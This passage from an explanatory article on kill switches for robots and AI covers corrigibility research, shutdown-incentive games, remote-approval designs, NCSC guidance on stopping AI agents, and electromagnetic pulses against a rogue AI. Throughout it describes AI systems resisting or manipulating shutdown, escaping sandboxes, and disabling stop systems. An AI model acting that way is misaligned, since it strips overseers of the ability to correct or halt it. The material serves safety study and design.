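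The one-third limit assumes that people are equally likely to make small and large mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes costly mistakes less often. Under one setting of their formula, this person wrongly stops the +10 action 12 percent of the time but wrongly allows the −20 action less than 2 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 7 to the robot, compared with 4 for acting. *The Off-Switch Game* calculates the robot's best choice only for particular kinds of belief and error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any kind by treating the person as rational but with goals that vary at random.

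Designers can't just make robots as unsure as possible, because a robot that knows very little about what people want will rarely propose anything useful, and the loss grows with the number of available actions. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person. If it could learn about U another way, it might disable the switch, get the information and then decide for itself.

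A robot's uncertainty also doesn't help if it is about the wrong question. Soares and colleagues had already described a system whose goal is to maximize people's internal satisfaction, and whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The system may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, and would study the matter carefully, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this result by assuming that the robot's goal is the person's own good and that the person's choices are the best evidence of it, but building a robot with that goal is most of the problem.

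Kaku's chip takes the person's place in the game. The robot should keep the chip if its shutdowns are good evidence of danger, and treat it as a hazard, like lightning, if they are mostly random. In the example of a million robots, the chip stops about 100 harmless robots for each dangerous one. A robot that cared only about people's welfare, and had no idea whether it was dangerous, would keep the chip only if a dangerous robot does about 100 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. That may well be true of robots that kill. But a robot that was sure it was harmless would expect any shutdown by its chip to be a false alarm.

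### Robots that learn from being stopped

A robot that learns by trial and error may come to avoid shutdowns without reasoning about them. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is caught outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. Working outside therefore earns an average reward of about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in.

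To prevent this, they make the interruption override the robot's choice of action rather than appear as an event in the outside world. In an email quoted in the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?*, Orseau says this makes the agent "believe" that it chooses to shut itself down. Whether the robot still learns to avoid the interruption depends on how it learns.

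One common method, Q-learning, calculates the value of each step as the reward it brings plus the value of the best action available next. In the warehouse, the best action outdoors is to carry a box, so Q-learning still values it at 1 no matter how often someone interrupts. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually takes next. Half of those actions are now forced shutdowns worth 0, so Sarsa gives a value of 0.5 and keeps the robot inside. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is "safely interruptible" under certain conditions, meaning the robot eventually behaves as if no one would interrupt it again. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it uses the action the robot would have chosen itself.

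The proof requires the button to fail sometimes during training, because a robot that people stop every time it tries something may never learn what would have happened. The probability that the button works has to rise towards 1, but only slowly. One allowed schedule is 1 − 1/ln(t) after t steps, with which the robot would still ignore about 7 percent of stop commands after a million steps. Other schedules make failures much rarer, but a manufacturer could hardly sell a kill chip designed to fail sometimes, so this training would have to take place somewhere safe.

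Orseau and Armstrong also show that an idealized agent, able to learn the best behavior in a huge range of environments, can be safely interruptible. They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent machine would have to resist shutdown. They leave open whether all learning methods can be safely interruptible, and mention methods that adjust a system's behavior directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers now use such methods to train many AI models.

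A robot that acts as if no one will ever interrupt it again has no reason to avoid the chip, but also no reason to prepare for a shutdown. If its owner switches it off at 2 a.m. every day, it should put down anything fragile before then. Orseau and Armstrong think such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats their problem as part of the larger problem of corrigibility.

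### Corrigibility

For Soares and colleagues, a corrigible system must let people correct it or switch it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety device such as a shutdown button breaks, the system repairs it or tells the programmers. The system also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it changes itself or builds new machines.

Their paper opposes restraining a system that already has reasons to resist, as Kaku's chip would. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil. A clever enough system might find a way around any restraint, so they want to remove its reasons to resist. But people can do both. A pressure cooker needs a sound design and a safety valve, and a chip would be worth having even if it stopped only some of the robots whose design had failed.

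Removing the reasons is difficult even in a very simple model. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for its normal work, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press its shutdown button. The robot can give up 1 point to make sure either that nobody presses the button or that somebody does. The designers decide how many points the robot gets for shutting down when someone presses the button.

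| Points for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Prevents the press | Causes the press | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 | Prevent it |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Leave it alone |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 | Cause it |

A robot that places too little value on being shut down protects itself from the button, while one that places too much value on it tries to get people to press the button. If that robot can't reach its own button, it might threaten or hurt people until they press it.

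*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless recommends building systems whose goal is to be shut down. It argues that such a system would press its own off button if it could reach it. A system that learned to escape human control would use that ability to switch itself off, so its goal would work like a tripwire and failure would usually be harmless. But the robot would be hard to use, because people would have to keep the button out of its reach for as long as they wanted it to work, and during that time it would have a reason to manipulate them. The paper argues that this problem is not very serious.

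In the example, the robot leaves the button alone at exactly 10 points, but the right number changes whenever its prospects do. A robot that wins a lottery, for instance, has more to lose from a shutdown. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. The system could defeat this plan by taking control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong therefore tries to make the system indifferent to the explosion. His method adjusts the robot's score after a shutdown so that the robot always expects the same score whether it is shut down or carries on.

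Soares and colleagues prove that a robot with such an adjustment shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any of its normal work to make a press more or less likely. But they also find two serious faults.

Such a robot has no incentive to make sure the machines it builds can be stopped. Suppose it writes software to control cranes and could make them obey the shutdown button with one extra minute of work. The adjustment compensates it in advance for anything that goes wrong after a shutdown, so it has no reason to do the extra work. If people then switched off the robot, its cranes might keep moving.

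The robot may also use the button to avoid bad luck. In the paper's example, a robot gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the robot expects 10 points if the button isn't pressed. The adjustment gives it the same amount after a press, so building the arm raises its expected score from 5 to 10. With a different goal, a robot might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

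Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating expectations might fix the trick with the coin. They consider the cranes a harder problem, because a robot that acts exactly as it would without a button will make no effort to keep the button working. If the designers tell it to preserve the button at all costs, it may waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

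### Thornley's shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley stated a narrower version of the problem in 2024. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. As Thorstad describes it, Thornley proves that under six assumptions an agent will meddle with the button, preventing the press if it would rather keep running and causing it if it would rather stop. Five of the assumptions are common conditions on rational choice, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the consequences of meddling and not about the meddling itself.

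Thorstad objects that the proof leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to stop. A trained dog that picks up something disgusting wants to eat it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request is evidence that a machine's owner expects a disaster, which gives the machine a reason to stop even if it had planned to continue. A machine that cared about human wishes would also object to disobeying a request, whatever the other consequences. Thorstad admits that this reply fails if machines are badly mistaken about human wishes or hardly care about them, but thinks people who fear a catastrophe have to show why machines would be like this.

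The reply is more convincing for a button than for a kill chip. A person can say "stop" and explain why, and the machine can learn from the explanation. Kaku's chip cuts the power without giving the robot a request to obey. The robot can only decide in advance whether to leave the chip in place, and it may know little about the chip except that it usually stops harmless robots.

Another argument is that training may not teach a robot to leave the chip alone. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assume that a system is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. If it then meets a new situation where it can shut down or do any of nine other things that keep it running, shutting down is best for at most about a tenth of those goals, provided the system gives enough weight to the distant future. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible. A model that has learned not to steal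 garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. His view is more convincing for ordinary situations, but a robot may have very little experience of kill chips, and he agrees that training should include more shutdown requests.

Thornley's own solution is an agent that has no preference between running for a longer or shorter time and compares only outcomes that last equally long. It would rather collect three coins than two in five minutes, but it has no preference between either outcome and anything it could get in two minutes.

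Having no preference is different from being exactly indifferent. Someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music will usually still be undecided if the law firm adds $100 to the salary, but someone exactly indifferent would now choose law. Armstrong's robot is exactly indifferent and needs constant adjustment to stay that way. Thornley's agent has no preference, and a lottery win could not give it one.

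In 2026 Carissa Cullen, Thornley and four colleagues trained agents to behave like this in small grid worlds. An agent moves between squares to collect coins and can step on a button that delays its shutdown. The reward fell when an agent kept choosing runs of the same length, so the agents learned to choose the length at random. The researchers scored neutrality with the formula −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible length. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer run 90 percent of the time scores about 0.47. They also divided the number of coins an agent collected by the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

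Thorstad replies that the second score doesn't reflect a large loss in performance. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run 100, an agent that always delays its shutdown collects 100 coins, and a neutral one collects 50.5 on average. Both get a perfect score, because each collects everything it can in the time it has. Thorstad calls this loss a high "safety tax" and doubts it is worth accepting before anyone has shown that machines would otherwise resist shutdown in a catastrophe. He says Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

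How much an owner loses by having a robot that is neutral about shutdown depends on what counts as a shutdown. The owner loses little if the robot doesn't try to postpone being switched off for the night, since the owner can switch it on again in the morning. But if a flat battery also counts, the robot has no reason to recharge itself, so someone else has to do it. Designers would have to make the robot neutral only about shutdowns by people or by the chip, and it would need to tell these apart from ordinary breakdowns.

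*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) brings the two lines of research together. It describes a game in which a robot can cause or block its own shutdown while trying to satisfy human preferences, which include an instruction to shut down or carry on. It requires the robot's preferences about its work and about the instruction to be independent of each other. The "non-Archimedean utilities" of the title are scales on which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. A designer could use such a scale to rank obeying a shutdown instruction above any amount of work, but would then have to prevent the endless checking that Soares and colleagues warned about.

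Thornley's agent would also have little reason to protect a kill chip from other people. If its owner, tired of false alarms, pays a mechanic to remove the chip, the agent can let this happen and still meet all three of Thornley's conditions. A robot that was corrigible in Soares and colleagues' sense would put the chip back, or at least tell its makers it was missing.

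## Disabling robots and AI systems from a distance

A kill chip has to detect danger by itself. If people can stop the robot from a distance, they can judge the danger themselves, but their decision has to reach the robot. Engineers can design the robot to run until it receives a stop signal, or to run only as long as it keeps receiving renewed permission.

A robot that waits for a stop signal keeps running if the signal can't reach it, perhaps because the robot is in a basement or somebody is jamming the radio. In the same situation, a robot that needs permission to keep running stops, even if nobody wanted it to. The dead man's handle on a train works the second way. The train brakes when the driver lets go, including when the driver faints.

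If a robot might resist being shut down, requiring it to receive permission to keep running has a clear advantage over sending a stop signal. The robot could avoid a stop signal by breaking its own antenna, but if it needed permission to run, breaking the antenna would shut it down.

### How long a robot can run without approval

Suppose a robot is meant to receive a new approval every hour and stops after missing three in a row. Each approval has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, independently of the others. The chance that a run of three losses starts at any given hour is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A year has 8,760 hours, so the robot would stop by mistake about once every 114 years.

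The robot is equally slow to stop when people want it to. After they withdraw approval, it runs for about two to three more hours, depending on how recently the approval was renewed.

A large fleet makes false stops more common. Chinese officials expect the country's factories to make more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots*. The table shows what would happen if 100,000 robots depended on hourly approvals.

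| Missed approvals before a robot stops | Longest run after approval ends | False stops a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | about 9 million |
| 2 | 2 hours | about 90,000 |
| 3 | 3 hours | about 900 |
| 4 | 4 hours | about 9 |

Three hours is far too long if a robot is attacking someone. Renewing the approval every minute would cut the delay to three minutes, but it would also create 60 times as many chances for a false stop, which would mean more than 50,000 false stops a year in the same fleet.

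The assumption that losses are independent is also too optimistic, because a network failure that blocks one approval will often block the next. If the server that issues approvals fails for more than three hours once a year, all 100,000 robots stop together, causing over a hundred times as many false stops as the random losses do. Backup servers would help, but people would then have to stop every server from issuing approvals, since a single one could keep a dangerous robot running.

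Waymo's driverless taxis had a related problem during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The cars can cross an intersection with dead traffic lights by themselves, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe. Waymo explained afterwards that the power cut had caused a spike in these requests, and that slow replies had added to the congestion.

A renewable permission also needs protection from the robot itself, which must not be able to write its own approvals, reuse an old one or turn back the clock. Engineers can give each approval a digital signature and an expiry time, and check both in hardware that the robot's main computer can't alter. As with the kill chip, a robot with hands might still tamper with that hardware.

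People also have to notice that something is wrong. If a server renews every approval automatically, the robot will still stop if it loses its connection, but otherwise it will keep running until somebody intervenes, just as it would with a stop signal.

### Factory robots, stolen harvesters and a toy that lost its maker

The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, requires an emergency stop. Another standard, ISO 13850, covers the design of the stop button, which is red on a yellow background. The button stays down after someone presses it, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

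A typical emergency stop lets a robot run only while a small current flows through its safety circuit. Pressing the button interrupts the current, and so does a broken cable, so the robot also stops if the switch fails. Technicians who stand near a robot to program it use a similar handheld switch with three positions. The robot moves only while they hold the switch in the middle position, and stops if they let go or clench their hand in fright.

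These devices work only if the machine doesn't resist being stopped and someone can act in time. A button on the wall is of little use to a worker already pinned by a robot arm. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017.

Remote disabling has also worked against human thieves. In spring 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that some of it traveled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves couldn't start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. Press accounts differ on whether the dealership or the manufacturer did it.

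The lock worked from across a front line, even though armed men held the machines. But CNN's source also said that the thieves were looking for experts to bypass it, and that they could still sell the harvesters for parts. A lock of this kind delays thieves, and the delay might be much shorter if the harvester itself were trying to bypass it.

Some home robots have stopped working although nobody considered them dangerous. Embodied, a Californian company, sold a talking robot for children called Moxie for about $800. In December 2024 it announced it was closing after an investment fell through, and Moxie would stop working because it relied on the company's online services. Owners of Jibo, an earlier home robot, received similar news in 2019.

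Neither company had set out to build a kill switch. But a robot that can't work without its maker's servers in effect has a renewable permission, which can expire because the maker runs out of money. For the children who talked to Moxie, this was a small abandonment, caused by a failed business deal and not by a superior machine. Embodied later offered software that would let owners run Moxie on their own server. That was good for the families, but a maker can't switch off a robot that no longer needs the maker's server.

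### When cutting the power is dangerous

Engineers use the term *safe state* for a condition in which a machine can do no further harm. A bench saw is in a safe state when it has no power. A legged robot, however, has to keep adjusting its motors to stay upright, so it falls if they lose power. TechSpot's *Qualcomm's humanoid robot demo went hilariously wrong* (2026) describes a humanoid collapsing on stage at the Computex trade show. A heavier robot could seriously injure a child if it fell on one.

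A driverless car should pull over before it shuts down, because stopping dead in the fast lane may cause a crash, and a plane has to land first. Many small drones fly back to their starting point or land when they lose contact with the operator, but this works only if the drone still has power and can determine its position.

As with the kill chip, a safe stop may depend on the computer that people no longer trust. One compromise is for an operator to order a humanoid to kneel and have a separate circuit cut its power 15 seconds later, whether or not it has obeyed. The standard for electrical equipment on machines, IEC 60204-1, already allows an emergency stop in which the machine uses power to brake before the power is cut. A hostile robot could do damage in those 15 seconds, and a hostile aircraft would have much longer, because the deadline would have to allow time for landing.

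An accident in August 2026 showed what can happen when a robot loses its remote-control connection and doesn't enter a safe state. A humanoid was performing at the World Robot Conference in Beijing when its connection reportedly failed. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* describes how it fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs while several engineers tried to restrain it and struggled to turn it off. A columnist for Mint, an Indian newspaper, writes that they had to pin it down to do so.

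These accounts rely largely on a video that spread online, so the cause is uncertain. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* adds that available reports point to a technical malfunction rather than a robot acting independently. Still, if the link did fail, losing it evidently didn't make the robot stop moving. Cutting the power while the robot was upright would have made it fall, but once it was on the floor there was little reason to keep the motors running.

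Mint's columnist wants every home robot to have a physical off switch that cuts the power that moves it and works without Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's cooperation. Such a switch would have helped in Beijing, but one on the robot's body is hard to reach while the robot is kicking. A handheld radio switch would let people stay clear. If the robot also stopped moving whenever it lost the handset's signal, a flat battery or broken transmitter would not leave it out of control.

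### China's off switch for simulated emotions

On December 2, 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots. One would require a switch that turns off only the robot's simulated emotions, presumably leaving it able to walk, lift and clean. Stan (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot ethics standard* that users could do this with one click, and that makers would have to keep robots from encouraging emotional dependence.

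The ministry has not written the standard yet. According to 周 and 张's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), the public could comment from December 3 to 9 on the plan to draft it. The drafting period is 18 months, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026). A requirement for an emergency stop might fit in one of two other planned standards, which cover mechanical and electrical safety.

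China's science ministry recommended something closer to an ordinary kill switch in guidelines it issued two days earlier. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), developers should provide for manual intervention so that people can suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operations. The guidelines cover research and development, and the report mentions no technical test for this ability to stop a robot.

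Two parts of the planned ethics standard could make it easier to stop a robot. One would give each robot a unique, unalterable identifier. The ministry wants this for tracing responsibility after an incident, but stopping a robot remotely also requires a reliable way to single it out among thousands. The other part concerns attachment to robots, and people who are less attached to a robot may be more willing to switch it off than Helena was to have Radius destroyed in Čapek's play.

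### Whoever captures the switch controls the fleet

A remote switch that works for the owner also works for anyone who steals access to it. The lock that stopped the harvesters in Chechnya could stop every connected harvester in a country during the harvest. A thief who took over the stop system for a fleet of hospital robots could shut them down and demand money to restart them. If the system also accepted new instructions, the thief could use the robots as well as stop them. Security researchers have shown that outsiders can take over some commercial robots from a distance.

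The damage an attacker can do depends partly on how the shutdown system is designed. If robots stop when they receive a signal, an attacker can halt them by forging the signal or keep them running by blocking it. If robots need regularly renewed permission to run, they are easier to halt, because the attacker only has to block the approvals. To keep a dangerous robot running, the attacker has to forge valid approvals or capture the server that issues them, which should be harder than jamming a radio.

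Owners can limit the harm by building a switch that can only halt robots. They can also require two people to agree before a large fleet stops. Suppose ten people hold keys, and each key has an independent 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year. If one key is enough, the chance that a thief gets control during the year is about 9.6 percent. If the switch needs two keys, the chance falls to about 0.4 percent.

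Requiring a second key reduces availability only slightly. If each of the ten people is reachable half the time, at least one is reachable 99.9 percent of the time and at least two are reachable 98.9 percent of the time. But these people probably sleep at similar hours and rely on the same telephone network, so the real figures would be lower. The same trick could also fool several of them.

An AI agent doesn't need a body to interfere with a robot's stop system if that system is on a network the agent can reach. Agents broke into the systems of several organizations in 2026, and IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether agents that can escape their limits could also turn off a kill switch.

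### Why software has no single plug

An AI agent usually has several parts in different places. A program keeps track of the task and carries out each step. It sends questions to a model, which may run in another company's data center, and it acts through outside services such as email, banks and databases. Stopping one part may leave the others running.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, published interim guidance on securing AI agents in August 2026, after several incidents in which agents took unauthorized actions. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organizations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. The NCSC adds that stopping the agent's own program may not be enough, and that operators may also have to cut its network access and its connection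 to the computers that run the model.

Stopping an AI agent's program ends the task on that computer, but another copy may be working on it elsewhere. Cutting the agent's network access leaves it running but keeps it from sending new instructions to outside services, unless it has found another connection. Cutting the agent's connection to its model leaves it unable to decide what to do next.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC wants organizations, where possible, to separate agents, supporting systems and the computers that run the model. This would make it easier to cut off one agent without shutting down everything else.

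Automatic restarts and backups can undo a shutdown. Data centers often use software that restarts any program that stops unexpectedly, because most crashes are accidents and customers want the service back quickly. If someone kills a rogue agent, that software may treat the shutdown as another crash and restart the agent. Operators also have to turn off automatic restarts, cancel scheduled jobs and make sure nobody later restores a copy of the agent saved in the middle of its task.

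Shutting down every copy of an AI system also gets harder as the number of copies grows. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 99.9 percent chance of stopping when told to, the chance that all of them stop is about 37 percent (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Raising the reliability of each copy to 99.99 percent increases that chance to about 90 percent. A copy that keeps running matters little if it only answers customers' questions, but much more if it can start new copies.

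#### Passwords that expire

The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. An agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems, should expire as soon as practical, so that its access ends unless renewed. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that the purpose is to make sure "agents don't operate in perpetuity."

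If an agent's credentials expire after an hour, it loses access to the payment system within an hour of the last renewal, even if nobody can find the computer it runs on. This works only for services that check the credentials. An agent that has broken in through a software flaw or stolen an employee's password may keep its access. The agent's other programs keep running, although they can do less.

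The NCSC therefore wants organizations to restrict agents before anything goes wrong. It recommends running them in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what they can reach, and blocking network connections by default. Turner describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from letting the agent connect to anything to giving it no outside connection and running its model on the organization's own computers. At that last level, an operator could stop the agent and its model by cutting the power to one room, but the agent would be much less useful. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in a sandbox and escape, so it recommends several layers of protection.

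Some work may not need an AI agent, and an organization with fewer agents has fewer to shut down. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), security agencies from five countries suggest that organizations consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, or drop tasks of little value.

#### Orders that have already gone out

Stopping an AI agent doesn't undo what it has already done. An opinion article in Gulf News describes an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system before it is stopped. The business still has to find out whether the payment is pending, has gone through or can be canceled. If the agent has changed customer records, someone has to correct them. An agent that controls a robot may already have sent it a long list of movements, so the robot needs its own stop control.

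An agent's actions can also affect many organizations besides its owner. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents. Stopping those agents would have prevented further break-ins, but each organization still had to check its own systems to find out what had happened. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in August that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

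To help with the cleanup, the NCSC advises organizations to keep records of what their agents do and, where possible, to prevent the records from being altered. It also suggests running new experiments during office hours, when more people are watching, and allowing them overnight or on weekends only after the controls have proved effective.

According to Gulf News, when OpenAI's monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the agent's activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that takes one action a second can take 1,800 actions in that time, so the rule limits the damage without preventing it.

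#### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that runs its model only on computers it owns or rents can at least find the copies it knows about and block its customers' access. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the United States would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt them. But Gulf News points out that a provider can't control copies that other people run independently. Jason Rebholz, who runs Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is almost impossible today, and compared it to shutting down the internet worldwide.

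Open-weight models can run without an internet connection, so a stop signal may never reach them. A developer could release a model with a program that checks every hour whether it still has permission to run, but this doesn't help much because users control their own computers and can remove the check. Even if the developer persuades 99 percent of users to delete their copies, the other 1 percent can share theirs.

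A permission requirement might work better if it were built into the hardware. In 2024 the researcher James Petrie described a design in which AI chips stop working unless they have an unused license from a regulator. A large open-weight model would then need licensed chips to run, no matter who had its files. The licenses would not affect chips that people already own unless someone could update them, and a model small enough for an ordinary laptop could run without a license. Whoever issued the licenses could also disable AI chips at hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong, and a thief who stole the signing keys could issue licenses to anyone.

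## Electromagnetic pulses and other shutdowns of a whole area

If people can't find every copy of an AI system or get a stop signal to every robot, they could use an electromagnetic pulse, a power cut or an internet shutdown to try to disable everything in the places where the machines might be. A pulse does the most damage to systems with long wires, such as power grids, and much less to small machines in metal cases, such as robots.

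### How a pulse damages electronics

An electric field pushes on the charges in metal, creating a voltage along it. For a short wire lined up with the field, the voltage is the field strength multiplied by the wire's length. In *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)*, Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010) use a peak field of 50,000 volts per meter, which puts about 5,000 volts on a 10-centimeter wire. A 1-centimeter wire would pick up 500 volts, and modern circuits normally run on only a few.

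Longer wires pick up more voltage, but in a power line the voltage is not simply proportional to length. The main pulse lasts about 23 nanoseconds, in which light travels about 7 meters, so the pulse has left one end of a long line before it reaches the other. The voltage therefore depends on the line's direction as well as its length.

The pulse carries surprisingly little energy. Savage and colleagues estimate that a 500-kiloton bomb exploding 75 kilometers up would spread a pulse over nearly 3 million square kilometers, and that the whole pulse would contain about as much energy as the electricity an American household uses in 53 days. The pulse is dangerous because it arrives so quickly, and because a device's own power supply can cause most of the damage. The pulse may briefly let current flow where it shouldn't, and current from the battery or the mains then burns out the parts along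 that path. Switching a device off prevents its power supply from damaging it this way, though a strong enough pulse can still destroy it.

Some devices would only need a restart. A pulse too weak to burn anything may still scramble the signals inside a computer, so a robot could freeze or fall over and be working again a few minutes later.

### Three pulses from one explosion

A high-altitude pulse comes from a nuclear weapon exploded above most of the atmosphere, at roughly 30 kilometers or higher. Gamma rays from the explosion travel down into the air and knock electrons off its molecules. The Earth's magnetic field turns these electrons in the same direction, so together they act like the current in a giant radio antenna. The radio wave they send to the ground is the first part of the pulse, called E1. Two weaker and slower parts, E2 and E3, follow. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research*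 (Horton, 2019) gives their maximum strengths on the ground.

| Part | How long it lasts | Greatest field | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | About a millionth of a second | 50,000 volts per meter | Electronics, and the insulation on power lines |
| E2 | Up to about a second | 100 volts per meter | Little, since it resembles a nearby lightning strike |
| E3 | Up to several minutes | Tens of volts per *kilometer* | Long power lines and the transformers connected to them |

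E3 would not directly affect a robot. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body for the electricity industry, used a value of 35 volts per kilometer in its final analysis. At that level, a 1-centimeter wire picks up less than a thousandth of a volt, but a 100-kilometer power line can pick up 3,500 volts. The slow current this drives through the grid can overheat transformers or make the voltage collapse across a region. A severe solar storm has a similar effect.

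Researchers disagree about how badly the grid would be damaged. EPRI worked with 63 electricity companies for three years and concluded that widespread damage to large transformers was unlikely. The electricity companies' trade association, EEI, adds in *EPRI EMP Report Grid Security Key Messages* that E3 alone would cause a regional blackout, not a national one. But E1 and E3 would arrive together, and Horton, in a slide presentation, expects a normal recovery from E3 only if companies have protected their equipment against E1. EPRI's finding also applies only to transmission systems, according to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*. Horton told the journal that a pulse "would hit everything", including the gas, water and telephone systems that the grid needs in order to recover.

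### Streetlights in Honolulu

Nobody has set off a high-altitude pulse over a modern city. The best evidence of its effects comes from 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union both exploded nuclear weapons in or near space. The American test Starfish Prime took place at around 11 p.m. Hawaiian time on July 8, about 400 kilometers above the Pacific near Johnston Atoll. Boatman (2022), in *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test*, reports that some streets went dark in Hawaii, nearly 900 miles away, and that the island of Kauai lost communications with the other islands.

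About 300 streetlights failed, in some 30 circuits. This was only about 1 percent of the lights there, but far more than the roughly four circuits that a severe storm typically knocked out. Vittitoe (1989), in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, checked whether the pulse could have caused the failures. One rival theory was that the flash in the sky had triggered the light sensors that switched the lamps on and off. Vittitoe rejected it because the sensors were built to ignore brief flashes, and because an engineer watching from a hillside had seen no lights go off and on.

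His calculations suggested that the pulse caused the failures. It peaked at about 5,600 volts per meter at Honolulu, a ninth of the 50,000 that planners use, and could produce just enough voltage to break down a fuse if the wires ran in certain directions. That would explain why only a few circuits failed. In each of them, the pulse made a spark jump across a small gap between two lead disks, and then the streetlights' own electricity melted the lead and shorted out the lamps. The bulbs were unharmed, and repairmen could fix a circuit in about five minutes by replacing the fuse or filing the disks clean.

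Starfish Prime is weak evidence that a pulse would be either harmless or catastrophic. Hawaii was far from the explosion, and its equipment used vacuum tubes and mechanical relays, which are much tougher than microchips. Savage and colleagues report that the Soviet tests, which were over land, damaged long lines, diesel generators and radar systems. They think a pulse would probably be a bigger problem today than in 1962, but they doubt that more than a very small fraction of vehicles would suddenly stop working. A car has short wires, a metal body and no cable connecting it to the grid, and the same is true of many robots.

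### A nuclear pulse against a rogue AI

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organization RAND, told Vox that in discussions of a rogue AI "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three of them: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and other AI systems sent to fight the rogue one. Vermeer chose options that could in principle reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

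The paper is about an extreme case in which an AI has spread around the world or soon will, can run without human maintenance, and is about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer argues that even then a nuclear pulse would make sense only if four assumptions held.

The first is that the pulse would break enough of the electronics the AI runs on. Shielding from buildings makes this doubtful. According to Vermeer, a building with metal siding and no windows cuts the field to a tenth, and many large data centers may offer similar protection. Most places would also receive much less than the peak field. In one explosion that Savage and colleagues modeled, the average field over the exposed area was about a tenth of the maximum. The next table combines the two effects.

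| Where the device is | Field (volts per meter) | Voltage on a 1 cm wire | Voltage on a 10 cm wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the strongest point, outdoors | 50,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| At the strongest point, in the metal building | 5,000 | 50 | 500 |
| At an average point, outdoors | about 5,000 | 50 | 500 |
| At an average point, in the metal building | about 500 | 5 | 50 |

Fifty volts on a short wire might still destroy an unprotected chip, but many devices have some protection against static electricity, which can reach thousands of volts when a person touches them. How much this protection helps against a pulse depends on the design. Vermeer thinks nobody can find out what a pulse would do without setting one off.

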